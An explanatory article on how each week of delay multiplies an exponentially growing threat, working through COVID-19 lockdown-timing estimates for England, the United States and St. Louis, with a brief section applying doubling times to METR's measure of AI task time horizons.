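# The cost of each week of delay when a threat grows exponentially

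## Exponential growth, doubling time and delay

On 16 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced voluntary social distancing against COVID-19, asking people in England to avoid large gatherings and limit their social contact. On 23 March he announced a mandatory lockdown, which closed schools and non-essential shops and restricted the time people could spend outside their homes. Italy had locked down on 9 March, and eight other European countries did so between 12 and 16 March. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) estimated that confirmed cases in England were growing by about a fifth every day at the time.

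The effect of a week's delay depends on how the threat grows. If it grows by a fixed amount each week, a week's delay adds that amount, whether the delay comes early or late. An epidemic in its early stage grows in proportion to its size, so a week's delay multiplies it. The same reasoning applies to anything else that grows this way, and people have recently begun to apply it to the capabilities of artificial intelligence.

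### Growth rate and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase over any short period is a fixed proportion of its present size. Money at compound interest grows this way. So does an epidemic while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, since twice as many infected people pass on twice as many infections. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means "very fast". Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially but take about 35 years to double.

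If each day's total of cases is a constant multiple of the previous day's, then each day's new cases are a constant fraction of all the cases so far. A graph of new cases against total cases is therefore a straight line until the growth rate changes, when it bends. Arnold and colleagues used this property and found two bends in the English data. Cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day until some date between 20 and 23 March, then by about 1.06 a day until between 3 and 7 April, and then by about 0.96 a day, which means that the epidemic was shrinking.

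The figure of 1.21 compares one day with the day before. For calculation it is more convenient to use a rate that compounds continuously, the growth rate r. A quantity that starts at N₀ then has, after t days, the size

N(t) = N₀ · e^(rt).

If the quantity becomes 1.21 times as large in one day, r is the natural logarithm of 1.21, or about 0.191 a day. The doubling time, T, is the time in which the quantity becomes twice as large. Setting e^(rT) equal to 2 gives

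T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / 0.191 ≈ 3.6 days.

The two numbers carry the same information, and a high growth rate means a short doubling time.

Early data give only rough estimates of the growth rate and doubling time. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, put the growth rate in the United Kingdom in mid-March 2020 at about 0.24 a day, a doubling time of just under three days. They warn that such estimates are highly sensitive to the range of days fitted, especially when numbers are small and growth is fast. Missing some infections does not bias the estimate if the share detected stays constant. If testing finds one infection in ten throughout, recorded cases double as fast as infections do. The estimate goes wrong when that share changes. If it falls, perhaps because laboratories reach their testing capacity, recorded cases grow more slowly than infections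 and the doubling time looks longer than it is.

In linear growth, a quantity rises by the same amount in each period. Suppose a country records 100 new cases on one day. The daily figure then rises by 21 cases each day if growth is linear, and by 21% each day if it is exponential.

| Time since the start | New cases a day, linear growth | New cases a day, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
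| 1 week | 247 | 380 |
| 2 weeks | 394 | 1,442 |
| 3 weeks | 541 | 5,476 |

Linear growth adds 147 to the daily figure every week. Exponential growth adds 280 in the first week, a little over 1,000 in the second and about 4,000 in the third. Yet both figures are 121 after one day, and after two days the linear figure is 142 and the exponential figure 146, a difference too small to detect in real case reports. Arnold and colleagues remark that "wait and see" is a familiar approach that is reliable for many routine problems. It works tolerably under linear growth, where the third week of waiting adds no more to the daily figure than the first.

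### What counts as delay

The delay, d, is how much later an effective response comes than it could have. A government can lose this time in noticing the threat, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, or waiting for the measure to take effect.

The United Kingdom was slow to detect new infections in March 2020, partly because of how it tested. From 13 March, people with symptoms were to isolate at home, and only those who later needed hospital treatment were tested. Pellis and colleagues estimate that symptoms appeared nearly five days after infection on average, and that British patients reached hospital about five days after that. The case count on a given day therefore reflected infections from roughly ten days earlier. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a policy that tightens and loosens in response to measured cases.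 Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced cumulative cases in the model by 80%. The version with the shorter delay used rapid public testing instead of hospital tests, and its policy could respond more strongly to changes in cases because the data were more recent.

A government also has to notice how fast the threat is growing. In mid-March, the United Kingdom's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, was using a doubling time of five to six days, in line with prominent early studies based mostly on Chinese data. On 20 March, two separate analyses at a meeting of the government's epidemic modellers gave a doubling time of about three days, and SAGE quickly revised its figure.

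The decisions that followed were quick. Ministers closed pubs and restaurants the same day. On 23 March Pellis and colleagues presented the modellers with a second finding, that any new measure would take at least nine days to show in the data, and Johnson announced the lockdown that evening. They credit their own analyses with providing key evidence for both decisions. This is a participant's account, and they also write that pressure for further measures was already mounting. The lockdown took effect almost immediately, with its first full day on 24 March.

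The time a measure needs to take effect is harder to determine. Arnold and colleagues place the second bend in the English data 10 to 14 days after the first full day of lockdown, which agrees with a lag of at least nine days. Their first bend comes only three to six days after the first full day of voluntary distancing, which seems too soon for a count made up largely of hospital patients. Pellis and colleagues count from the advice to isolate at home on 13 March, and nine days later is 22 March. The two groups seem to have seen the same bend and attributed it to different measures.

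Part of this lag is in observation. A lockdown can reduce infections on its first day while recorded cases keep rising for more than a week, because the people now arriving in hospital caught the disease earlier. Some of the lag is a real delay in reducing infections, since people confined together continue to infect others in their households. A government that wants to see whether one measure has worked before adding another waits out both parts of the lag, and if the measure was too weak, the epidemic keeps growing in the meantime.

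The delay d counts only avoidable time. If a lockdown takes ten days to work whenever it starts, those ten days follow an early lockdown as well as a late one, so they cancel out of the comparison. Suppose a government notices an outbreak three days later than it could have, argues for two days longer than it needed to, takes one extra day to issue the rules, and loses another because people are slow to follow them. Then d = 7 days. The delay multiplier, the factor by which the threat grows in that time, depends only on the total, however the lost days are divided among these steps.

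### The reproduction number

News reports during the pandemic gave more space to another number, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the value of R when everyone is susceptible and no control measures are in place. R₀ determines what share of transmission a government must prevent to stop the epidemic from growing, which is three quarters if R₀ is 4 and half if R₀ is 2.

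But R contains no unit of time. If two diseases both have an R of 2, but people infect others four days after catching the first and eight days after catching the second, new infections double every four and every eight days respectively, and a week's delay does far less harm with the second. Pellis and colleagues give an example from COVID-19. An early study estimated an R₀ of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, assuming that infections passed from person to person about as slowly as in SARS, a related disease. An R₀ of 2.2 is also compatible with a doubling time of about three and a half days if people pass the virus on sooner. Conversely, Pellis and colleagues could derive values of R₀ anywhere from 2 to 5 from a single growth rate of 0.25 a day, depending largely on how much transmission they assumed to happen before symptoms.

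The doubling time is therefore more useful than R₀ for deciding how urgent a response is. It is also easier to obtain, since it can be calculated directly from case counts without a model of how the disease spreads. Pellis and colleagues suspect that attention to R₀ in early 2020 helped distract people from how fast the epidemic was growing.

### Counterfactual estimates

In separate interviews on 7 June 2020, John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on SAGE, said that the delay to England's lockdown had probably caused many deaths, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, maintained that the government had acted at the right time. Case records alone cannot settle this dispute, because they show only what happened with the lockdown date England chose. The dispute calls for a counterfactual estimate, which uses a model to estimate what would have happened if one thing, such as the date of a measure,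 had been different. Every figure for the deaths caused by a week's delay is a counterfactual estimate.

Arnold and colleagues took the three growth factors they had estimated from the real epidemic, moved both changes in growth one week earlier, and simulated the epidemic to 1 June. They repeated this 100,000 times with growth factors drawn at random around the estimates, to show how much uncertainty in those factors affected the result. They also ran the simulation with the real dates, which gave about 158,000 confirmed cases by 1 June, compared with the 154,000 England had recorded. This close match supports the model's description of the real spring, but it cannot test what the model predicts would have happened if growth had changed a week earlier.

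The estimate assumes that the government's measures caused the changes in growth. Arnold and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that an epidemic is unlikely to slow naturally while most people remain susceptible. That is a good argument against the idea that the virus was running out of people to infect, but a weaker one against the idea that people alarmed by the news from Italy were already staying at home. The simulation also assumes that the same measures would have worked equally well a week earlier, when fewer people had died and the public had less reason to comply. Other counterfactual estimates make different assumptions, which will explain much of any disagreement between them.

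### Artificial intelligence and the time horizon

Some measures of AI capability have doubled every few months, so people now ask how much a government's delay matters there too. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found that one such measure doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster later in that period. Public rules have taken shape more slowly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits emerging bit by bit from state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress, while a few prominent researchers were warning of a possible catastrophe within months. Many people dispute the premises of those warnings, and even most researchers who fear extreme risks from AI expect them to be a few years away.

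*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose a model nearly always succeeds at programming tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes, succeeds about half the time at two-hour tasks, and nearly always fails at two-day tasks. Its 50% time horizon is two hours. If a model released some months later has a 50% time horizon of four hours, the doubling time is the number of months between the two releases.

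To find the number, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended. A model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

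A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its reliability varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours at the time of that analysis. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, who would need longer than a colleague already familiar with it. METR expects horizons to differ widely for other kinds of work, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it has examined.

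## What a fixed delay costs under steady growth

### The delay multiplier

Suppose a response could have taken effect at time t, when the threat had the size N(t), and takes effect d days later instead. Under steady exponential growth, the size at the later date is

N(t + d) = N₀ · e^(r(t + d)) = N(t) · e^(rd).

The delay has multiplied the threat by e^(rd). Since r = ln 2 / T, this factor is e^(ln 2 · d/T), and since e^(ln 2) is 2, the delay multiplier is

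M = 2^(d/T).

The exponent d/T is the number of doublings during the delay. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, there are two doublings in a week, so M is 4. M doesn't depend on the starting size or the date, so a week's delay multiplies outbreaks of 50 and 50,000 cases by the same factor.

The effects of successive delays multiply. *Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China* used a simulation that follows individual people. In it, postponing China's control measures by one day raised cumulative cases on 15 March by 32.1%, and postponing them by two days raised cumulative cases by 73.4%. Two compounded increases of 32.1% come to 74.5%, close to the simulated two-day figure.

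Epidemiologists often count the delay in generations of infection instead of days. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) gives the multiplier for a response k generations late as R^k, where R is the number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2.5, the outbreak is 2.5 times as large after a delay of one generation and 15.6 times as large after three. The rule is the same as for a delay counted in days, and the length of a generation converts between the two.

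A shorter doubling time raises M steeply. Putting T/2 in place of T gives

2^(d/(T/2)) = 2^(2d/T) = M²,

so halving the doubling time squares the multiplier. If a week's delay multiplies a threat by 4, it multiplies a threat that doubles twice as fast by 16. Against a slow threat the squaring hardly matters, because a multiplier of 1.04 becomes only 1.08.

The table gives M for several delays and doubling times, with a month taken as 30.44 days, a twelfth of a year.

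| Doubling time | 1 week's delay | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 4 | 256 | 67 million | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 1 week | 2 | 16 | 8,192 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 month | 1.17 | 1.89 | 7.9 | 3,980 |
| 4 months | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.68 | 7.9 |
| 7 months | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 3.3 |

A week's delay quadruples the fastest threat in the table and adds about 2% to the slowest. A 13-week delay against a threat that doubles monthly and a 52-week delay against one that doubles every four months both multiply the threat by 7.9, because each delay spans about three doublings. No epidemic could grow by the largest factors in the table, because 33 doublings from a single case would produce more cases than there are people in the world.

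### The final total

So far M describes the size of the threat on the day the response takes effect. Most cases may occur after that day, while the epidemic is shrinking, and a delay multiplies those too.

Let P be the number of new infections a day at the peak. Before the peak the daily number grew at the rate r, and adding up all those days gives P/r. After the peak it falls at the decline rate s, and adding up those days gives P/s. The total is therefore about

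P × (1/r + 1/s).

The result is approximate because it assumes that the growth extends back indefinitely and that the decline continues until nothing is left. A delay multiplies the peak P by M and does not change the bracketed term, so it also multiplies the total by M.

Arnold and colleagues estimated daily growth factors for England of 1.21 at first and 0.96 under lockdown, which give r = 0.191 and s = 0.041 if we leave out the intermediate period of slower growth. The bracket is then about 30 days, 5 before the peak and 25 after it. An epidemic that peaks at 1,000 new cases a day produces nearly 30,000 cases, more than four fifths of them after the peak. If the response comes a week later, the peak is 3,800 a day and the total is about 113,000.

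Deaths follow the same rule if the share of patients who die stays constant. Arnold and colleagues assume this but note that with fewer patients, hospitals might have had more time for each, which would have lowered the share who died. In that case, the delay would multiply deaths by more than M.

### Extra time under control measures

A delay also lengthens the restrictions. During the delay the threat grows by the factor e^(rd), and the response then has to undo that growth at the rate s. If a government means to keep its measures in place until cases fall to a chosen low level, it needs x more days than it would have needed after a prompt start, where

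e^(rd) · e^(−sx) = 1, so x = r·d/s.

With the English figures, r/s is about 4.7, so each day of delay adds nearly five days of lockdown. A week's delay adds 33 days, close to the 34 in the simulation by Arnold and colleagues. Because the restrictions also begin a week later, they end about 40 days later than they could have.

The extra time grows much more slowly than the number of infections. Doubling the delay doubles the extra time but squares M, the factor by which the delay multiplies infections. The extra time is longer when infections decline slowly, and epidemics often shrink more slowly than they grew.

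In *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes*, Hondou (2020) derived the same relation in terms of the reproduction number, R. In his model, the days of growth multiplied by how far R is above 1 equal the days of recovery multiplied by how far R is below 1. After ten days at an R of 2, infections therefore take 20 days at an R of 0.5 to return to their starting level.

Hondou used this to test the argument that a government should wait because it saves money on every day without restrictions. He compared delaying with holding R at 1 from the first day. Over the example's 30 days, both courses have an average R of 1 and end with as many infected people as they started with. Hondou assumed that each further reduction in R costs more than the one before, since a society can begin with cheap measures such as handwashing and only later has to close businesses. Under that assumption,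 ten days without restrictions followed by 20 strict days always cost more than 30 moderate days, even before counting the extra illness.

That result depends on the government bringing infections back to their starting level. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (2025) models three years of an epidemic under the best possible policy after an initial delay. As the delay grows, the cost of the measures mostly falls, but the cost of the infections rises by more, so the total still goes up. The results probably differ because a larger first wave leaves more people immune, and the policy can use that immunity. The formula r·d/s suits a government that intends to push cases back to a low level, as England's did in the spring of 2020.

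### A week earlier and a week later

The percentage effect of acting a week earlier or later depends on which date is the baseline. If the total with the actual date is 1, acting a week earlier reduces it to 1/M, a saving of 1 − 1/M. Acting a week later raises it to M, an increase of M − 1. With M = 4, the earlier response saves 75% and the later one adds 300%. The saving can never exceed 100%, however fast the threat grows, but the increase has no limit. When growth is slow, the two figures are close. With M = 1.17, the saving is 15% and the increase is 17%.

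Even specialists can easily confuse the increase over the earlier number of cases with the share of the later total that an earlier response would have prevented. Contreras and colleagues consider a response one generation late in an epidemic with an R₀ of 2. In their continuous model, the number of cases grows by a factor of e, or 2.72, during the delay. They say the delay adds 63% of the cases present at the earlier date, but 63% is the preventable share of the later total. By their own preceding equation, the delay adds 172%.

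*Modeling the impact of national and regional lockdowns* simulates earlier and later lockdowns in a hypothetical, slower French epidemic, with an R of 1.5 before lockdown. Locking down on 10 March 2020, a week before the real date, led to 2,105 fewer deaths, and locking down on 24 March, a week after it, led to 2,653 more. Under steady growth, the ratio of added deaths to avoided deaths is M, because (M − 1) divided by (1 − 1/M) is M. With the ratio of 1.26 found here, the formula predicts about 6,000 additional deaths for a two-week delay, and the simulation produced 5,913.

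Each week of delay multiplies the threat by the same factor but adds more to it than the week before. Suppose an outbreak of 100 cases doubles every 3.5 days, so it quadruples each week. The first week of delay adds 300 cases, the second 1,200 and the third 4,800, which is about three quarters of the total increase over the three weeks.

A government that delays for the first week sees 300 more cases, perhaps too few to notice in a large country, and may conclude that waiting another week is harmless. Acting a week sooner prevents the same proportion of cases whether the government is early or late. After three weeks of delay, acting now instead of a week from now still avoids three quarters of the total to come, provided that growth has not slowed.

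### The trigger level

Hospitals can admit only so many patients, and a government may want to know how long it can wait before that limit is out of reach. Let L be the limit and suppose the threat has the size x when the government starts its response. The threat goes on growing until the response takes effect, and reaches x × M. For x × M to stay below L, the response must start while

x < L/M.

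The delay used to calculate the trigger level has to include the whole time from the trigger until growth stops, including any unavoidable lag. Such a lag cancels out in a comparison of two possible lockdown dates, but patients fill beds as quickly during it as during any other delay.

If a health service has 8,000 beds for epidemic patients, a delay of 14 days and a doubling time of 3.5 days, occupancy doubles four times during the delay. M is therefore 16, and the trigger is 500 occupied beds, when nearly 94% of the beds are still empty. Occupancy then reaches 1,000 on day 3.5, 2,000 on day 7, 4,000 on day 10.5 and 8,000 on day 14. If the government waits until half the beds are full, which many people would consider cautious, it will need 64,000 beds by the end of the delay.

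Adding hospital beds gains little time. Doubling L doubles the trigger level, but the threat grows from the old level to the new one in one doubling time. Pellis and colleagues made this point in 2020. If cases double every three days and a measure takes nine days to show any effect, cases could grow eightfold in the meantime, and the extreme effort of doubling hospital capacity would gain three days.

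An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because T is in the exponent. If the planners in the example mistakenly believe that the epidemic doubles weekly, they calculate an M of 4 and set the trigger at 2,000 beds, and demand then peaks at 32,000 beds.

The simple rule can also set the trigger too high, even with a correct doubling time. In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, Casella (2020) calculated that active cases (people who had tested positive and not yet recovered) rose between lockdown and their peak by a factor of 8 in Italy and 10 in France. Using his figures for the reporting lag and the growth of new cases just before the lockdowns took effect, the simple rule, 2^(d/T), gives only about 3.3 for Italy and 4.8 for France. The difference arises because people remained ill for about a month. Active cases can keep rising while new cases fall, as long as more people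 fall ill each day than recover.

For beds, then, the divisor must be the full rise in the number of patients, which exceeds M when patients stay long. Casella estimated that about 4% of active cases in Italy needed intensive care. At that rate, 1,000 intensive care beds are enough for 25,000 active cases, and dividing by 8 puts the trigger at 3,125 active cases. He suspected that politicians untrained in mathematical modelling would struggle to grasp the size of this factor and might discover it too late.

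Officials in Austin, Texas, asked for a trigger of this kind in 2020. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to look for the rule that would keep the metropolitan area within its roughly 3,240 hospital beds with the fewest days of lockdown. Under the resulting rule, a lockdown would begin when the weekly average of new hospital admissions passed 80 a day, or 215 a day after September 2020. By then many more people in the model were immune, which presumably slowed growth and made the same lag less harmful. The rule assumed that the city would shield its most vulnerable residents almost completely. With weaker shielding, the first threshold fell to 30.

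Duque and colleagues also calculated that an overly cautious trigger of 50 admissions a day, chosen by judgement, would have protected the hospitals too, but with more than 150 additional days of lockdown. L/M is the highest safe trigger. Whether to accept the drawbacks of a lower one is part of the wider question of when to act early.

### Shortening the delay or slowing the growth

M depends on the delay and the doubling time only through their ratio, d/T. Halving the delay or doubling the doubling time therefore reduces M to its square root. In the hospital example, cutting the delay from 14 days to 7 reduces M from 16 to 4, and so does slowing the epidemic to one doubling a week. Either change raises the trigger from 500 beds to 2,000. Either also halves the extra control time r·d/s, which equals ln 2 · (d/T) / s.

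Partial measures are therefore useful even when they cannot stop an epidemic. Casella found that the doubling time of new cases in the United Kingdom rose from 3.4 to 5.8 days about ten days after Johnson announced voluntary distancing. Over another ten-day lag, the slower growth reduces M from 7.7 to 3.3. To achieve the same reduction at the old doubling time, the government would have had to cut the lag to just under six days.

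Faster testing shortens the measurement delay without restricting anyone's movements. In the simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, a shorter delay reduced cases and allowed restrictions to be 6.7% milder on average.

The ratio sets a tighter limit on governments that continually adjust restrictions to hold cases at a tolerable level. Casella used control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as autopilots, to calculate that this approach is reliable only if the total delay is less than 0.225 of the doubling time. In terms of M, the threat can grow by no more than 17% before a correction takes effect. With the delays of nine to 12 days that he considered typical, cases would have to take at least 40 days to double, which he translated into an R below about 1.1. Halving the delay would raise the limit only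 to 1.2. He derived these limits for one well-understood class of policies, and no theorem extends them to all policies.

### Where the formula fails

Exponential growth ends when a threat runs out of room. The simplest description of this is logistic growth, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below a ceiling K:

dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K).

Growth is almost exponential far below the ceiling, where the bracket is close to 1, and almost stops near the ceiling. Under logistic growth, the ratio of the part already reached to the part remaining, N/(K − N), still grows exponentially, so a delay multiplies that ratio by M, rather than the threat itself. The table shows how much the threat grows when M is 4.

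| Share of the ceiling before the delay | Share after the delay | Actual growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | × 3.9 |
| 10% | 31% | × 3.1 |
| 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |
| 90% | 97% | × 1.08 |

An epidemic slows because infected people increasingly meet others who are already immune. In the standard model that Contreras and colleagues use, R falls in proportion to the share of people still susceptible, and the growth rate is proportional to R − 1. If R₀ is 2, the growth rate has dropped by a fifth once a tenth of the population is immune. As the epidemic slows, further delay adds little harm because most of the harm it could cause has already happened. In *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions*, the total cost rises with every day of delay but always stays below the cost of an uncontrolled epidemic.

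Growth can also slow long before immunity matters. Casella fitted his model to the first waves in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom, and in all four the doubling time lengthened before the effects of lockdown appeared. In France it went from 2.8 to 5.3 days, although the government had enforced no measures that could explain the change. He suggested that the outbreak in Italy might have frightened people into changing their behaviour. A week's delay gives an M of 5.7 with a doubling time of 2.8 days and 2.5 with one of 5.3 days. When the growth rate changes during the delay, the correct multiplier is e^(rd), where r is the average rate over the delay. A multiplier based on the first days of an outbreak will usually be too high, though it will be too low if doubling times shrink.

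When there are very few cases, M is only an average over possible outcomes. One infected traveller may infect nobody or ten people. In the simplest random model of an epidemic, an outbreak with an R₀ of 2 that starts from one case dies out by itself half the time, while one that starts from ten cases does so about one time in a thousand. Contreras and colleagues note that most pathogens that cross from animals to people fail to establish themselves. At that stage, a week's delay may make no difference, or it may let an outbreak grow until it is unlikely to die out by chance. Small numbers also make the growth rate hard to measure, which is why Arnold and colleagues began their analysis only once England had more than 100 confirmed cases.

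The totals and control times in this section assume that the response turns growth into decline, which requires preventing more than a share 1 − 1/R₀ of transmission. A weaker response leaves R above 1, so the epidemic keeps growing, though more slowly, and the formulas don't apply because there is no decline rate s. Such a response delays most of the wave rather than preventing it, and starting it earlier mainly lengthens the delay.

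A response that only just succeeds has a similar problem, because r·d/s becomes very large as s approaches zero. Casella put R in the United Kingdom at 0.97 after the lockdown, and on his fitted values new cases would have fallen by less than half a percent a day. Arnold and colleagues found a fall of 4% a day in England. A week's delay adds about a year of restrictions at Casella's rate and about a month at the rate Arnold and colleagues found. Much of the gap is probably due to testing. Casella used all reported cases, which rise when a country tests more people, whereas Arnold and colleagues used only cases among hospital patients and health and care workers, for whom the testing criteria stayed fairly stable.

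## What one week cost in the first COVID-19 wave

Several research groups have estimated how many cases or deaths a government would have avoided by acting a week sooner in March 2020. For each estimate, dividing the total for the later action date by the total for the earlier one gives a weekly factor. Under steady growth this factor equals the delay multiplier M, so any difference between it and the growth measured at the time must have another cause.

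### England, one week earlier

Arnold and colleagues found two changes in the growth of England's cases, and attributed one to voluntary distancing and the other to lockdown. In their simulations, they moved the dates of both changes. The table gives the average results up to 1 June.

| Timing of the measures | Confirmed cases | Hospital deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dates | 158,339 | 27,974 | 46,393 |
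| One week earlier | 40,947 | 7,234 | 11,998 |
| Two weeks earlier | 10,494 | 1,854 | 3,075 |

Acting a week earlier avoids 74% of the cases, and acting two weeks earlier avoids 93%. The first week avoids about 117,000 cases and the second only another 30,000, because the epidemic was much smaller at the earlier date. Each week divides the total by almost the same factor, 3.87 for the first and 3.90 for the second. The formula gives 1.21⁷, or 3.80. In the five versions of the model that fitted best, early growth ranged from a factor of 1.204 to 1.228 a day, or 3.7 to 4.2 a week. The agreement is unsurprising because the simulation is itself exponential growth with the dates moved.

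The formula for extra time under restrictions, r·d/s, matches the simulation less well. In the simulation, new cases fell to 636 a day by 1 June, after 69 days of full lockdown. With measures a week earlier, they reached that level after 35 days, which is 34 fewer. The formula comes within a day of that difference only with the rounded decline factor of 0.96. With the decline factors from the five best-fitting versions, 0.965 to 0.969, it gives 40 to 44 days. The article doesn't explain the gap. Either way, starting a week earlier shortens the lockdown by about half or more, but a small error in a slow decline rate can change the formula's result by more than a week.

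Arnold and colleagues estimated deaths by multiplying cases by a fixed ratio, 11.7% for hospital deaths and 29.3% for all deaths. The ratios are so high because the case count covered mainly hospital patients and health workers, and the second ratio also includes deaths outside hospital. This method assumes that deaths fall by the same 74% as cases. On that assumption, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 21,000 hospital deaths, or 34,000 deaths in total.

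They trust the hospital figure more because, they argue, care homes had something close to a separate epidemic, driven by a lack of protective equipment and by patients moving between hospitals and care homes. An earlier lockdown would probably have done less there. They cite two other UK models with similar results. Dagpunar estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 72% of first-wave deaths, about 28,000, and Dropkin put the number at 30,000.

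### A lower estimate for England

On 10 June 2020 Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London and a former member of SAGE, said that locking down a week earlier could have halved deaths. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which Ferguson co-wrote, reported a similar figure from a much more detailed model.

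Knock and colleagues modelled each of England's seven health service regions separately. Their model divides people by age, separates care homes from the wider community, and tracks infected people from exposure through illness to recovery or through the stages of hospital care. They estimated the transmission rates and severity that best matched several kinds of data together, including daily deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys of blood donors. Then they changed the date of the lockdown and reran the model.

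| Timing | Deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Real date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right. The weekly factor is 1.9 for the earlier date and 2.7 for the later one, both well below the 3.9 from Arnold and colleagues. A factor of 1.9 corresponds to a doubling time of seven and a half days, which is hard to reconcile with the three days government modellers estimated in mid-March.

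Care homes explain part of the difference. They accounted for 28% of deaths by 1 August, their deaths peaked on average 13 days after hospital deaths, and Knock and colleagues estimate that transmission inside them kept rising after lockdown began. In the extreme case where an earlier lockdown prevented no care home deaths, other deaths would have to fall by a factor of 2.9 to produce the overall result. That is closer to the measured growth but still below it. The extreme case is also unlikely, since most regions with larger community outbreaks also had larger care home outbreaks.

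The higher factor for the later week is also odd, because steady growth would make the two factors equal and growing immunity would make the later one lower. The difference may not be real, because the uncertainty is wide. If we treat the real-date figure of 48,600 as exact, the intervals allow a factor from 1.3 to 3.1 for the earlier week and from 1.9 to 3.7 for the later one.

The national figures also combine very different regions. Knock and colleagues estimate that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country, so the national lockdown came at a later stage of their outbreaks. A further week's delay would have raised deaths by 117% in London (a factor of 2.2) and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire (a factor of 3.5). The proportional increase is smaller in London because its outbreak was further along. The regional figures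 are very uncertain, but they illustrate that one national lockdown date means a different delay for each region.

Knock and colleagues also varied the date on which the lockdown ended. In their model, keeping it for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by 2 December (interval 1,100 to 14,100). Starting it a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 by 1 July. That is about 3,300 lives per day for an earlier start and about 600 per day for a later end. The starting date mattered more because infections were multiplying when the lockdown began and scarce when it ended. They add that a smaller first wave could have allowed a larger second one, unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward.

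### The United States and New York

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University built a model of US counties and the travel between them. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how transmission had changed in each county up to 3 May 2020. The United States had no national lockdown, so they took all the changes in transmission that followed 15 March and simulated the same sequence starting a week earlier, on 8 March. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* gives their results.

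| Avoided by 3 May | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| US confirmed cases | 53% | 91% |
| US deaths | 49% | 91% |
| New York area confirmed cases | 73% | 97% |
| New York area deaths | 78% | 97% |

The one-week figures give a factor of about 2 for the country and about 4 for the New York metropolitan area. New York's outbreak was dense and fast, while the national total includes many places where the virus was spreading more slowly. The 3 May cut-off also hides some of the benefit where cases had levelled off without falling much, because starting everything a week earlier leaves an extra week of cases to count before that date.

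The model estimates that acting two weeks earlier would have avoided 91% of cases, which does not fit steady growth. If each week avoided 53% of the remaining cases, two weeks would avoid 78%. Acting a second week earlier therefore reduces the remaining cases by a factor of about 5. This suggests that growth was faster in the first week of March than in the second, but the Columbia researchers do not discuss it.

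The one-week estimates shrank as the researchers revised the study. A summary of the first preprint, Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), gives reductions of 62% in infections and 55% in deaths. The version Arnold and colleagues cite has 57% and 54%, and the peer-reviewed version has the 53% and 49% in the table. The implied factor for cases fell from 2.6 to 2.1, although the question had not changed. The two-week estimates, however, rose from 89% in the version Arnold and colleagues cite to 91% after peer review.

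The Columbia researchers also modeled a second round, in which every county relaxed its measures on 4 May and brought them back after either two weeks or three. The extra week added about 215,000 confirmed cases and 23,000 deaths by 1 July. It raised the daily peak by only about a fifth, from 35,288 new cases to 42,560, because the epidemic was already very large. A week in March, when the epidemic was still small, multiplied it several times over. These figures come from the preprint, since the researchers updated only the March estimates after peer review.

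### Comparing the weekly factors

The city of St. Louis and the surrounding county acted early and together. Researchers at Washington University School of Medicine modelled a response two weeks later and estimated that hospital admissions by 15 June would have reached about 19,600, instead of the actual 2,246. That is 8.7 times as many, or a factor of 3.0 for each week of delay.

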